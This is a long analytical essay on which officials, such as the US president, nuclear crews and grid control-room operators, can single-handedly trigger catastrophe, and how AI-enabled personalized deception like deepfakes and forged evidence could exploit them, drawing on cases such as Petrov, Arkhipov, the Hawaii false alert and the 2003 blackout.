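# People who can cause a catastrophe alone, and how exposed they are to personalized AI deception

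## What it means for one person to hold catastrophic power

Most organisations divide the power to do serious harm among several people, so that others have a chance to stop one person's error or malice. A few posts lack that division. The best-known is the presidency of the United States. As Knight-Boyle explains in *All the King's Weapons* (2025), the president can order the use of nuclear weapons even if every adviser objects. There may be other such posts in electric grids, financial firms and the companies that build advanced AI.

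Public worry about such posts has mostly been about the holder's state of mind. Knight-Boyle's examples include Richard Nixon's heavy drinking and John F. Kennedy's strong pain medication. But a sober, loyal and careful official can also cause a disaster if someone has deceived them about the facts.

Suppose a control-room operator at an electricity company takes a video call from a fake supervisor with the right face and voice. The caller mentions the operator's current project by name, sends fabricated readings that fit the story, and asks for an emergency action. The operator believes the caller and gives the order personally, with real credentials, in the ordinary way. Could that one order cause a catastrophe, and would anyone be able to stop it?

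The call is synthetic media, meaning text, sound, images or video that AI has generated or altered. It is also a deepfake because it imitates a real person. Finally, it is personalized deception because the caller used knowledge of this operator's work and colleagues, so unlike mass-mailed deception, it would not work on anyone else.

### The path from evidence to action

Grave decisions follow roughly the same path everywhere. A person receives evidence, decides what to do, and sends an order. A person or machine checks the order, and others then carry it out.

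A deceiver can interfere at any stage, from the evidence behind a decision to the people who carry it out. Before the decision, they can supply forged evidence, which is false material meant to make a person with real authority decide wrongly, like the readings in the operator's inbox. They can distort the decision itself through pressure, such as a deadline that leaves no time to call a colleague. An impostor can also bypass the decision-maker by sending a forged order, an instruction that falsely appears to come from someone entitled to give it. Or they can manipulate the people who check orders or act on them.

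The usual checks come after a decision has been made, so they don't protect the person making it from being deceived. Authentication, which means checking who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, can expose a forged order but not a genuine order based on a false belief. For example, the code card that a US president carries confirms that the caller is the president, but not that enemy missiles are really in the air. That requires verification, which means checking whether what a message says is true through sources the deceiver does not control.

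Organisations have two other common defences. A two-person rule requires two authorised people for an action, each able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step. Insider-threat programmes look for people with legitimate access who might cause harm, on purpose or not. Neither is well suited to a deceived insider, such as the operator on the video call. A second operator who saw the same readings might well agree with the first, and a programme that looks for grudges, debts or foreign contacts would not flag a loyal employee doing the job.

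### Four tests for a single point of authority

A single point of authority is a post whose holder can start a grave action alone, with no one able to block or reverse it in time. Four tests pick such posts out:

1. Ability: the holder has the formal right to start the action, or the practical ability to start it whatever the rules say.
2. Consent: nobody else has to agree first.
3. Reversal: nobody can stop the action or undo it before the harm occurs.
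4. Harm: the result would be catastrophic.

The ability test covers both rights and practical means because people often have one without the other. A technician may have the passwords to a system but no right to shut it down, while a minister may have the right to give an order but be unable to give it without a dozen cooperative staff. The technician may be the better target for a deceiver. The reversal test depends on speed. A bank that can claw back a payment within a day is protected against a theft that takes a week to complete, but not against one that takes an hour.

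The harm test needs a numerical threshold for "catastrophic", because otherwise anything alarming would pass. Under one simple threshold, an action is catastrophic if it is likely to kill at least a thousand people, or to leave at least a million people without electricity, water or access to their money for a week or more. These figures are a choice, and the same tests work with higher ones. They exclude many events that make headlines, such as the theft of tens of millions of dollars from one company, the crash of a single airliner, a regional blackout that ends overnight, or a market plunge that reverses the same afternoon.

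The word "likely" also limits how far down a chain of consequences to look. Other people's reactions count if an informed observer would expect them, as most would expect some nuclear response to a nuclear attack. The word excludes harms that depend on a series of further improbable choices. Without that limit, the driver whose wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 brought Archduke Franz Ferdinand within range of his assassin would count as having held catastrophic power.

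Three other roles are easy to confuse with this one. A single point of information is a person who cannot order the action but whose report the decision-maker depends on. A veto-holder can prevent the action but not start it, so deceiving them achieves nothing unless somebody else already wants to act. A subordinate who could refuse has no formal say in the decision but might decline to carry out the order.

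Most of the difficulty in applying the tests comes from that last role. Almost every order passes through someone who could in principle refuse, so if that were enough to fail the reversal test, hardly any post would pass. A possible refusal should count as a safeguard only if the subordinate would have a reason and enough time to refuse, and if others could not bypass them. Often others could. For example, Knight-Boyle notes that in a squadron of US land-based missiles, two of the five launch crews are enough to launch, so the six officers in the other three could refuse without effect. Deception also removes the reason to refuse, because a deceived superior, unlike a raving one, sounds calm, follows procedure, and can show the evidence.

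### Three hard cases

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite system that watched for American missile launches. The system was meant to give Soviet leaders a few extra minutes to decide whether to react, as Korducki writes in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025). That night it reported five incoming missiles. Petrov judged the reports false. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* repeats the common view that his decision prevented a mistaken nuclear attack on the United States and its allies.

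Petrov's job was to register apparent launches and report them to his superiors, according to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures in automated systems. "All I had to do was reach for the phone," he told BBC News in 2013. The decision whether to launch was not his, although an online encyclopedia article, also titled *Stanislav Petrov*, credits him with a "decision not to launch a retaliatory nuclear strike". He therefore fails the ability test, since he was at most a single point of information.

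Whether Petrov was even that depends on what else his superiors could see. The account in the AI Incident Database describes retaliation as the Soviet protocol, but the encyclopedia article cites Russia's mission to the United Nations as saying that several sources had to confirm an attack first. This claim is second-hand and comes from a government with an interest in looking careful, so it is weak evidence. Either way, someone in a post like Petrov's can report an attack that isn't happening or dismiss a real one, and a deceiver might want either error.

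Vasily Arkhipov is harder to place because sources disagree about whose consent was needed to fire his submarine's nuclear torpedo. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 dropped small explosive charges to make it surface, not knowing that it carried the torpedo. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, came close to using it, and Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who happened to be aboard, helped dissuade him. In the version "usually told", according to National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man*, a captain could fire only with the consent of all three senior officers on board, which would make Arkhipov a veto-holder. The same article calls the exact details controversial. Peace News, a British pacifist paper, states the consent rule as fact without giving a source, and an online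 list, *A list of people who could've started a nuclear war*, gives a different rule, under which most such submarines needed the consent of only the captain and the political officer.

Accounts from men who were there give little support to the three-officer rule. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on B-59, described the scene in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, available from the National Security Archive. The compartments were at 45 to 50°C, men were fainting from bad air, and the captain, Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. He shouted that the war might already have started and ordered the torpedo made ready. Then he consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov mentions no rule that required Savitsky to consult them.

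So far as anyone knows, Arkhipov spoke about the episode in public only once, in a 1997 talk now in English as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He left out his own part, but he quoted the captains' instructions on conventional weapons, which allowed their use on orders from the navy's commander-in-chief or under armed attack. He concluded that everything depended on how one read the situation. For the nuclear torpedo, the National Security Archive (2012) reports that captains had oral instructions to fire if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. According to *Papers*, a 2002 Lawrence Journal-World report from the Havana conference that made the story famous, Arkhipov told Savitsky that this condition had not been met, an argument that would make sense if the decision was Savitsky's.

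Accounts differ even on whether the submarine was underwater or on the surface when the danger came. Orlov says it was underwater. The National Security Archive (2022), relying largely on Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, says it was on the surface, after American aircraft flew in low with searchlights and gunfire. In that account, Savitsky called for an emergency dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment blocked the ladder. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. In the historian Serhii Plokhy's version, as summarised by Peace News, Savitsky got below and gave the order, and Arkhipov had to shout down to halt the preparations. None of the four other men whose accounts the Archive compares witnessed the exchange on the tower.

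On the better-documented facts, Savitsky was close to being a single point of authority. His instructions left the judgment to him, Moscow was out of reach, and nobody could have called the torpedo back. Sherwin writes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited* that it carried a 15-kiloton warhead, about the force of the Hiroshima bomb, and he thinks an American nuclear response would have been certain. Savitsky's crew still had to prepare and fire the weapon, and might have refused. Arkhipov looks more like a respected colleague with a better view than someone who held a veto. If the three-officer rule did exist, Savitsky fails the consent test, and the system worked as designed. Otherwise, he was stopped by a blocked ladder and by who happened to be on board.

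Savitsky misread real events, and nobody had set out to deceive him. The United States had sent Moscow a description of its signalling charges, but the Soviet captains later said they never received it (Peace News believes that B-59 did). Any order Savitsky gave would have been genuine.

On 13 January 2018, a single warning officer sent the people of Hawaii a false alert of an incoming ballistic missile. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), written for the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator that investigated, describes what happened. At 8:05 a.m. a supervisor at the state's emergency management agency began an unannounced drill by phoning the incoming shift and pretending to be US Pacific Command. He played a recording that opened and closed with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the words "this is not a drill", contrary to the agency's own script.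 Three warning officers were listening on speakerphone. The one at the alert terminal chose the template for a live alert, clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt, and sent the alert at 8:07.

The FCC's final report in April accepted that the officer had believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. Many other accounts, including Knight-Boyle's, say the employee pressed the wrong button. In a written statement, the officer reported hearing "this is not a drill", missing the word "exercise", and believing the threat was real. Wiley had cautioned in January that the FCC could not fully judge whether this was true because the officer had refused an interview. Messmer, Cournoyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing nuclear weapons risk*, separate slips, where someone does what they did not intend, from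 mistakes, where the intention itself is wrong. A box that asks "Are you sure?" may catch a slip, but someone who believes a missile is coming would still confirm the alert.

The warning officer passes three of the tests. One person could send the alert, the agency required no colleague or supervisor to agree, and no one could take the alert back. A cancellation at 8:12 stopped further transmission but left the message on every phone that had received it, and the agency did not send a correction over the same channels until 8:45. The case fails the harm test. The alert caused panic and jammed telephone lines, but Pacific Command already knew that there was no missile. Knight-Boyle asks what the same error might do during a confrontation with a nuclear power. That is a fair worry, though a phone alert could lead to a nuclear launch only through people who have far better ways to detect a missile.

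Afterwards, the agency began requiring two officers for every alert. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee that a second officer's approval would have prevented the error, since only one employee was mistaken. She was surely right about that morning, but the other officers knew the threat wasn't real only because the recording also contained the word "exercise". A deceiver would have had no reason to include that word. All three officers might then have believed the threat was real, and requiring a second approval would not have helped. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once.

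### The worry as an argument

The case for concern has four premises:

1. Some posts are single points of authority, as the four tests define them.
2. A deceiver can mislead the people in those posts into using their power.
3. AI makes such deception easier to carry out, or better aimed.
4. Existing safeguards do not stop an order that a deceived holder gives.

If all four premises are true of the same post, one well-constructed lie to the person holding it could cause a catastrophe, and AI has made that more probable. Showing that each premise is true of some post is not enough. Fraudsters' success at fooling accounts clerks is weak evidence that a president surrounded by advisers and independent sensors could be fooled, and a post with no safeguards does not create this risk if its holder cannot do catastrophic harm. Some estimate of the chance that all four hold together is still needed,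 even if the harm is so large that a small chance would matter.

The three cases only partly support the second premise. They show trained people in high-stakes posts forming, or nearly forming, false beliefs from bad evidence within minutes. But none of the cases involved a deceiver or AI, and in two of them someone's doubt prevailed. Messmer and colleagues, who consulted 35 former officials and experts from 13 countries, count disinformation and cyber activity among the reasons that the risk of miscommunication between nuclear states is growing. This finding is based on expert judgment, not measurement, and mostly concerns governments misreading each other rather than a deceiver studying one official.

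The third premise contains two claims, which matter for different posts. Cheaper deception means more attempts, which is serious where thousands of people hold some dangerous access and an attacker needs to fool only one. It matters much less for a head of state, because there is one target and a hostile intelligence service could always spend years on a tailored lie. To add to that danger, AI would have to make the lie more convincing or enable attackers who could not have managed it before.

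## Who can order the use of nuclear weapons

More is public about how the United States would launch nuclear weapons than about any other country's procedure, so the presidency is the best place to start applying the four tests. But *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), a history of how presidents have handled this power, notes that the Pentagon instruction on the subject is not public. Outsiders rely on an unofficial Pentagon handbook, briefs written for Congress, and former officials willing to talk. The central rule, that the president alone decides and need not consult anyone, is well documented. The timings and the contents of the launch message are less certain, because most of the information about them comes from former officers and journalism.

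### From warning to launch

If another country fires missiles at the United States, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines and send the data through ground stations to three command centres. One belongs to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning organisation in Colorado, and another to Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces. The third is the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real.

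An emergency conference follows on secure lines. According to Knight-Boyle, who interviewed two former insiders about the procedure, more senior people join as the situation becomes clearer. In a massive surprise attack, the head of Strategic Command or the duty officer in charge of the Pentagon centre would probably bring in the president at once. Some advisers might be unreachable.

If the president wants to discuss a nuclear strike, the duty officer convenes a second, formal conference. A military aide who stays near the president carries the "football", a briefcase with communications equipment and a "black book" of strike options that lawyers have reviewed in advance. The president can pick one of these options, ask planners for a new one, or do nothing. Planners could prepare a small new strike fairly quickly, but not one with hundreds of weapons.

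To give the order, the president uses the identity code on a card known as the "biscuit". According to Kos and Gibbons, Bill Clinton reportedly lost his card for months, and Jimmy Carter's went to the dry cleaner's in a suit. The Pentagon centre then turns the order into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted text of reportedly about 150 characters. It names the strike plan and the launch time, and contains codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Launch crews check the message against sealed codes in their own safes.

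General Robert Kehler, who led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, gave the warhead flight times below in written answers. Those answers are printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), the record of a November 2017 hearing. Knight-Boyle collected the other figures.

| Step | Published estimate |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Almost at once |
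| Commanders tell the president | A few minutes after launch |
| Ground radars pick up the missiles | About 10 minutes after launch |
| The president decides | Under 10 minutes from being told |
| The Pentagon centre sends the order | About 1 minute |
| US land-based missiles fire | As little as 2 minutes after crews receive the order |
| US submarine missiles are ready | About 15 minutes after crews receive the order |
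| The attacker's warheads arrive | 30 to 40 minutes after launch from Europe or Asia, under 15 from a nearby submarine |

Once fired, the missiles cannot be recalled or disarmed. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope".

The pressure to decide quickly comes mostly from the land-based missiles, which sit in fixed silos that an attacker can hit. Submarines at sea are much harder to find. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina argue that the fear of losing the silos pushes a president to launch before anyone has confirmed the attack. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, replied to Knight-Boyle that the pressure exists mainly in a surprise attack. In a crisis that builds slowly, the military would already have sent more submarines to sea and put bombers on alert, so losing the silos would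 matter less.

### The launch crews' votes

Each squadron of fifty land-based missiles has five launch crews of two officers. A crew checks the message, enters the number of the strike plan, unlocks the missiles with the codes supplied, and turns its keys at the set time, which counts as one vote. A launch takes two votes, so one rogue crew cannot launch the missiles alone, but a launch can still go ahead if up to three crews are lost or refuse. If an attack destroyed the underground control centres, an airborne command post could fire the missiles instead. On a submarine, a launch reportedly needs four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer.

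The launch crews could not judge whether the order was wise. Kehler, who spent part of his early career in a missile launch centre, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he'd had no way to know whether a target was legal and relied on the people above him to have settled that. The crews' votes guard against a launch the president did not order, but offer very little protection if the president orders a launch mistakenly.

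### When the military wakes the president

At the same hearing, Peter Feaver, a Duke University political scientist who once worked for the National Security Council, distinguished an emergency in which the military wakes the president to report an attack from one in which the president wakes the military to ask for an attack.

When the military warns of an attack, the president has minutes to decide, and the people best placed to doubt the evidence have just vouched for it. Feaver described them as already cooperating, since they raise the alarm and present the options. He thought everyone on the panel believed that the system would carry out whatever order the president gave. Kehler said that warning of an attack under way would put commanders "into a playbook" whose legality lawyers had settled long before. He could imagine circumstances in which he would still have said "Wait. Stop.",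 even with little time, but he did not describe any formal step for doing so.

People have ended false alarms before by doubting the warnings. Senator Jeff Merkley gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a list of more than a dozen false alarms, including one in 1979 that he blamed on a training video. Feaver credited people who looked at the warnings and concluded that they had time to wait. In the cases Kehler knew of, operators had caught the error long before anyone considered striking back. This is somewhat reassuring, but these alarms were accidents, and nobody had deliberately made the false signals consistent with one another.

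When one person decides, that person's main source of information has "enormous and irrevocable influence", according to *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In this kind of emergency, that source is the warning system and its crews. They are spread over more than one command, so no single officer appears to be the only source of information, but the president would receive their combined judgement as a single assessment.

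### When the president wakes the military

If no missiles are on the way, officers can take their time. Feaver said the president would need the help of many people who had not heard of any emergency, and that their questions would slow the process down.

Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he would first have called his own operations centre to find out what was happening and why the president was asking about nuclear weapons. He would then have considered whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake, the conditions US policy sets for nuclear use. Kehler said that without a satisfactory answer, which he calls an "entering argument", the officer who takes the call should tell the president that the military needs more information, rather than say no. An officer who concluded that the order was illegal would have to refuse it. General John Hyten, a later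 head of Strategic Command, said that senior officers would then offer the president legal alternatives.

Senator Ron Johnson asked Kehler how this would end. Kehler said he would have told the president, "I am not ready to proceed." When Johnson asked what would happen then, Kehler said he did not know exactly. Brian McKeon, the Pentagon's acting policy chief under Barack Obama, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the president could tell the defence secretary to order the commander to act and, if the commander still refused, could replace either of them. McKeon called that a constitutional crisis. This process would take time, but the president might still get the strike.

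The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a short brief for members of Congress, describes a narrower role for the officers. The president may ask for advice, but the advisers must then transmit and carry out the order. Kehler's duty to refuse covers only illegal orders, so it doesn't let anyone refuse a legal order merely because it is a terrible idea.

Kehler's account did not reassure Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who has introduced bills to limit the president's power. He told the hearing that the country should not trust generals or protocols to check a president. He said the people who were supposed to resist an illegal order had "all pretty much been hired by the President", and he expected them to think alike. McKeon had said earlier that four-star generals "are not shrinking violets", and Kehler's old post requires Senate confirmation and usually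 goes to someone with decades of service. Markey's argument is still the stronger one. The officers may be independent, but that depends on who holds the jobs, and the president has a large say in that.

Both sides were thinking of a reckless president. A deceived president is a different problem, because officers would judge the order by the facts as they understood them. McKeon said the clearest case of an imminent attack would be enemy missiles on their launch pads and good intelligence that the enemy meant to fire them at the United States, not just test them. If that intelligence were forged, an order to strike first would still look lawful.

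Kehler's questions would still help. His call to the operations centre would probably expose a false report of missiles already in flight, because the centre has its own access to the warning data. A false report about an enemy leader's intentions is harder to expose, because no sensor measures them. But there would be time to ask other agencies, and each new person who saw the evidence might notice a flaw.

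War would make such a deception easier. Weaver told Knight-Boyle that he did not much fear a president who went mad on a quiet day, but that there was little protection against one who was "erratic in a war". In wartime the president's legal authority is wider, and officers already have reason to discuss nuclear weapons. A misled president would have the same freedom to act.

Senior officials have twice tried to add their own check on a president's nuclear orders. In 1974 James Schlesinger, Richard Nixon's defence secretary, was alarmed by Nixon's behaviour and told military officials to come to him or to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before acting on a nuclear order. After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if an order came from Donald Trump. Neither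 man had the legal power to stop a nuclear order. Kos and Gibbons report that Milley told the Speaker of the House he was not in the chain of command but was in the "chain of communication".

Milley had also called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 because US intelligence indicated that China's leaders feared an American attack. He later testified that he was certain Trump had not intended to attack. A direct call was one way to correct the Chinese leaders' false belief.

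The evidence for a third story is much weaker. In spring 2026 a retired CIA analyst claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had kept Trump from using the nuclear codes during a meeting on Iran. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* reports that Newsweek found nothing to corroborate the claim.

### Delegated authority and submarine captains

Presidents have sometimes delegated this power, as Knight-Boyle documents from declassified papers. In April 1956 Dwight Eisenhower allowed air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. Instructions he approved in 1959 also let certain commanders respond to a major attack with nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president or had no time to try. In January 1961 national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned President John F. Kennedy that a subordinate commander who was out of contact could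 start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative.

Between 1957 and 1968, other standing orders, code-named Furtherance, called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. Lyndon Johnson had them revised in October 1968, after every adviser at a meeting urged him to.

The last advance permission for a US commander to use nuclear weapons without a presidential order seems to have ended in 1992. It let the head of NORAD use low-yield weapons to defend the United States and Canada, under strict conditions and after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. Submarine crews that lost contact with Washington still had the technical means to launch, and the Pentagon did not finish fitting coded control devices to all their missiles until 1997. Details of past delegations are still secret,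 so the claim that none remains in force rests largely on the word of former officials.

Each delegation of authority gave a deceiver another person to target, usually one with less information than the president. It also gave a deceiver a reason to cut communications, since losing contact with Washington was one of the conditions for acting. Savitsky, the captain of B-59, was in much the same position in 1962.

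American submarine captains today might question an order that arrived without warning. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) cites reports that captains are expected to make contact if a launch order seems out of place, and at least one captain has said he would insist on a justification. These accounts are evidence about attitudes, and no published rule supports them.

### Other nuclear states

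Lewis and Tertrais compared all nine nuclear-armed states. They distinguish the legal and political authority to use nuclear weapons from the physical ability to use them, and conclude that in most of these countries authority is held at a much higher level than ability. France and Russia appear closest to the American model, in which one elected president decides. They expect the decision to be collective in Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel, even where the prime minister has the legal power to decide alone. They describe China's system as probably more collective than the American one, though they note that this may have changed under Xi Jinping. They found very little about North Korea.

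Much of this is inferred from each country's form of government. Many nuclear-armed states other than the United States give a role to the defence minister or the head of the general staff. The consent test depends on the details of that role, which are often unclear. A minister who must supply a code is a real check, unlike one who is only present. Almost every nuclear-armed state claims to require two people at some point in the process, but this is weak evidence that the leader needs anyone's consent, because the United States has two-person rules at every stage except the president's decision.

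A few governments have stated who can order the use of their nuclear weapons. India announced in January 2003 that only a political council chaired by the prime minister could authorise it. North Korea's 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un all decisive powers over its nuclear forces, and requires an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system. Official statements like these show what a government wants others to believe, which may differ from what it would do.

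Arrangements for launching after the government has been destroyed are especially hard to assess. Russia's Perimetr system is meant to get a launch order through if an attack has cut off the leadership. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish it from the fully automatic "Dead Hand", a Soviet idea that they say was never put into practice. They say that somebody has to switch Perimetr on and that a person remains involved in the decision. It is unclear who that person would be or what evidence they would see.

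In Britain, each prime minister writes letters for the commanders of the missile submarines to open if an attack has destroyed the government. The contents are secret, but the commonly reported options include retaliating, not retaliating, and leaving the choice to the commander. A commander who opened a letter would already have concluded that the government was gone, and would have no superior left to ask.

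### The case for sole authority

The US president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the military. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General George Marshall wrote on a memo about the next atomic bomb that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. Three years later, Harry Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. Defenders of sole authority say it still serves that purpose, because it takes the decision away from many armed people and gives it to one elected civilian. Senator Marco Rubio told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that voters weigh this responsibility when they elect a president, and warned against "bunker lawyers" who might disobey any order they disliked.

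The other main argument is deterrence. Nuclear weapons must always be usable when the president orders it and never otherwise, which Feaver calls the "always-never dilemma". He wrote that an enemy who thought a clever first strike could prevent any reply would have a powerful incentive to strike early in a crisis. Defenders therefore want a system that can respond within minutes, even if other officials are dead or out of reach. Kehler argued that nobody can foresee every scenario, so limits written in advance might weaken the deterrent, and that conflicting signals could leave crews confused or paralysed at a critical moment. Rubio worried that allies might build their own nuclear weapons if they came to doubt American promises. Participants in a discussion summarised by CSIS also feared that limits would delay a response to an imminent attack and make the president's authority less certain.

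These arguments do not all support the same power. Speed matters when missiles are in flight, but it does not justify letting one person start a nuclear war after days of reflection. The bill that Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025 would require congressional approval only for a first strike. McKeon opposed changing how the executive branch makes the decision, but believed the Constitution already requires a president to go to Congress before starting such a war. On deterrence, Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries take states less seriously when they make these decisions collectively. The argument from civilian control is stronger, but it mainly addresses the danger of a rogue officer and does little to address that of a misled president.

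Knight-Boyle criticises sole authority at length but concludes that it may be the best available arrangement while nuclear weapons exist, because the alternatives, including requiring a second official's consent, have legal and practical problems of their own.

There is no sign that the rule changed in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on 19 November, reviews the year's diplomacy, hearings and bills and mentions no new limit on the president. This is weak evidence, though, because the report is about reducing risk between states.

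The Pentagon is replacing many parts of its nuclear command network, which some estimate at 250 separate systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Knight-Boyle points out that the old network was largely safe from cyberattack because it was not connected to the internet, and expects the modern one to be more exposed. The new equipment could eventually matter more to a deceiver than any change in the law.

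### Who passes the four tests

A US president who is responding to a warning passes all four tests. The president's right to give the order is undisputed, nobody else has to agree, and no one can call the missiles back once they are launched. Weaver's example of a strike that might be lawful involved seven million Russian civilian deaths. Subordinates are no real safeguard, because they believe the warning too, they have only minutes, and two crews out of five are enough to launch the missiles.

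When the president acts unprompted, the tests of ability, consent and harm give the same results, but reversal is doubtful. Senior officers would have time to object and might have good reason to. An order without supporting evidence would probably stall, although Kehler would only call its success "implausible". An order backed by good forged evidence would get further, but only if the evidence also convinced the people questioning the order, so the deceiver would have to fool a group.

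Under the published rules, no one else in the American chain of command can start a nuclear strike alone. The head of Strategic Command can delay an order but cannot give one. Missile and submarine crews do not have the codes they need until the launch message arrives. Officers at the Pentagon command centre can produce that message but have no authority to send it without the president's order. The number of officers who would have to act together to send it is not public, so the conclusion that none of them could send it alone is partly an inference.

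Abroad, Kim Jong Un very probably has the power to cause a nuclear catastrophe alone, and the presidents of Russia and France probably do. Xi Jinping may. The prime ministers of Britain, India and Pakistan are less likely to have it, though the main obstacle in Britain may be custom, which a frightened prime minister with only minutes to decide could ignore. If the prime minister's letter of last resort left the decision to a British submarine commander, that commander would come close to having this power, but only after a real catastrophe or a very convincing imitation of one, and would still need a crew willing to fire.

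## Who can act alone in electric grids and in finance

Far more people hold emergency powers in electricity and finance than in any nuclear chain of command. Grid control rooms are staffed day and night, and the staff on shift, like the operator on the fake video call, are allowed to cut off a city district without anyone's approval. A trader can also enter an order worth tens of millions of dollars without approval. There are thousands of these people, and they are easier to reach than a president. It is unclear whether most of them meet the tests of reversal and harm.

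### What grid operators may order

Supply on an electric grid has to match demand from second to second. When a line fails, the power it carried shifts at once to other lines, which may overload and fail too, in what engineers call a cascade. To prevent cascades, North American operators must run the grid so that it could keep working after losing its most important line or generator. After a loss, they have 30 minutes to make the grid able to withstand another.

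A control-room operator at a transmission company watches the lines and substations in one area, switches equipment, and tells power stations and local distributors what to do. A reliability coordinator oversees a region containing many such areas and directs the companies in an emergency. In 2003 North America had 18 coordinators for about 140 areas. One coordinator, the Midwest ISO, covered 37 areas and more than a million square miles.

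The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the United States and much of Canada. NERC's *Transmission Operations* requires a transmission operator to keep its area reliable by acting itself or instructing others. Power stations and distributors must follow these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. Reliability coordinators have wider powers. An earlier version of their standard, NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (2011), required them to have the authority to change generation, reroute power or reduce load immediately.

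Load shedding reduces load by cutting off some customers so that the rest of the grid survives. NERC's *EOP-011-1 Emergency Operations*, since replaced by a later version, required emergency plans to include manual load shedding that operators could carry out in time to help.

A "transmission operator" in these standards is a company, so the standards do not settle whether the person on shift must phone a manager first. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) is clearer about individuals. It found that dispatchers had both the authority and the responsibility to cut off customers when nothing else would keep the system secure, and had "substantial latitude" to decide when an emergency existed. The Task Force also wanted the law to protect operators from liability and retaliation when they cut off customers under approved guidelines.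 This makes sense because hesitation can black out a whole region, but it also means that an operator who has been deceived about an emergency has been trained to act without waiting.

EU law similarly lets a national transmission company disconnect customers by hand to stop an emergency from spreading. For some problems, neighbouring companies agree on the response in advance. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), describes a procedure that it maintains with its French counterpart, RTE, for damping oscillations, which are swings of power and voltage across the grid. One of the procedure's main measures is to change how a high-voltage link between the two countries operates. Staff who follow such a procedure use less personal judgement than an operator who declares an emergency alone.

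### What limits one operator's mistake

Automatic devices called relays disconnect a line or generator when measurements at the site show a fault. Other devices cut off blocks of customers if the grid's frequency falls too far, a sign that demand exceeds supply. In Britain in August 2019, a sudden loss of generation triggered such cuts. Over a million customers lost power for nearly an hour, but the national grid kept running, according to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the British energy research centre UKERC. These devices respond to physical measurements, so deceiving an operator does not by itself stop them from working.

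Relays can also spread a failure, because they protect equipment first and each disconnection adds load to the remaining lines and generators. Protecting equipment still speeds recovery, since undamaged equipment can return to service in hours or days, while a large transformer may take many months to replace.

Neighbouring grid operators are the other main limit. Under NERC's rules, a transmission operator must tell its coordinator and any affected neighbours about actions that could cause an emergency. It does not need their permission, but they have their own measurements and may notice that the stated reason does not match them. A mistaken order to shed load is also easy to reverse, because if the shortage never existed, there is enough power to reconnect everyone, usually within minutes or hours.

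### Ohio, 14 August 2003

On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, worked for more than an hour with false information about their grid because of a software failure, not deliberate deception. The alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. By 14:54 two servers had failed. The company's computer staff received automatic pages and restarted one of them, but they did not tell the operators or check with them that the alarms worked again.

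Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines hit overgrown trees and shut down. People outside FirstEnergy's control room noticed signs of trouble. The neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), had already phoned at 14:32 about a brief fault on a line the two companies shared. It called again at 15:19, and FirstEnergy's operator replied that there had been no alarms, so there was no problem. AEP then dismissed some of its own correct readings as a "fluke". An operator at the Perry nuclear plant called three times, saying on the first call, "I know something ain't right." At 15:42, a FirstEnergy operator told the computer staff that the system seemed to be badly broken. At 15:56, control room staff still thought the fault was on AEP's system: "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

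Ten minutes later another major line disconnected, and the failure spread far beyond Ohio. The blackout affected about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

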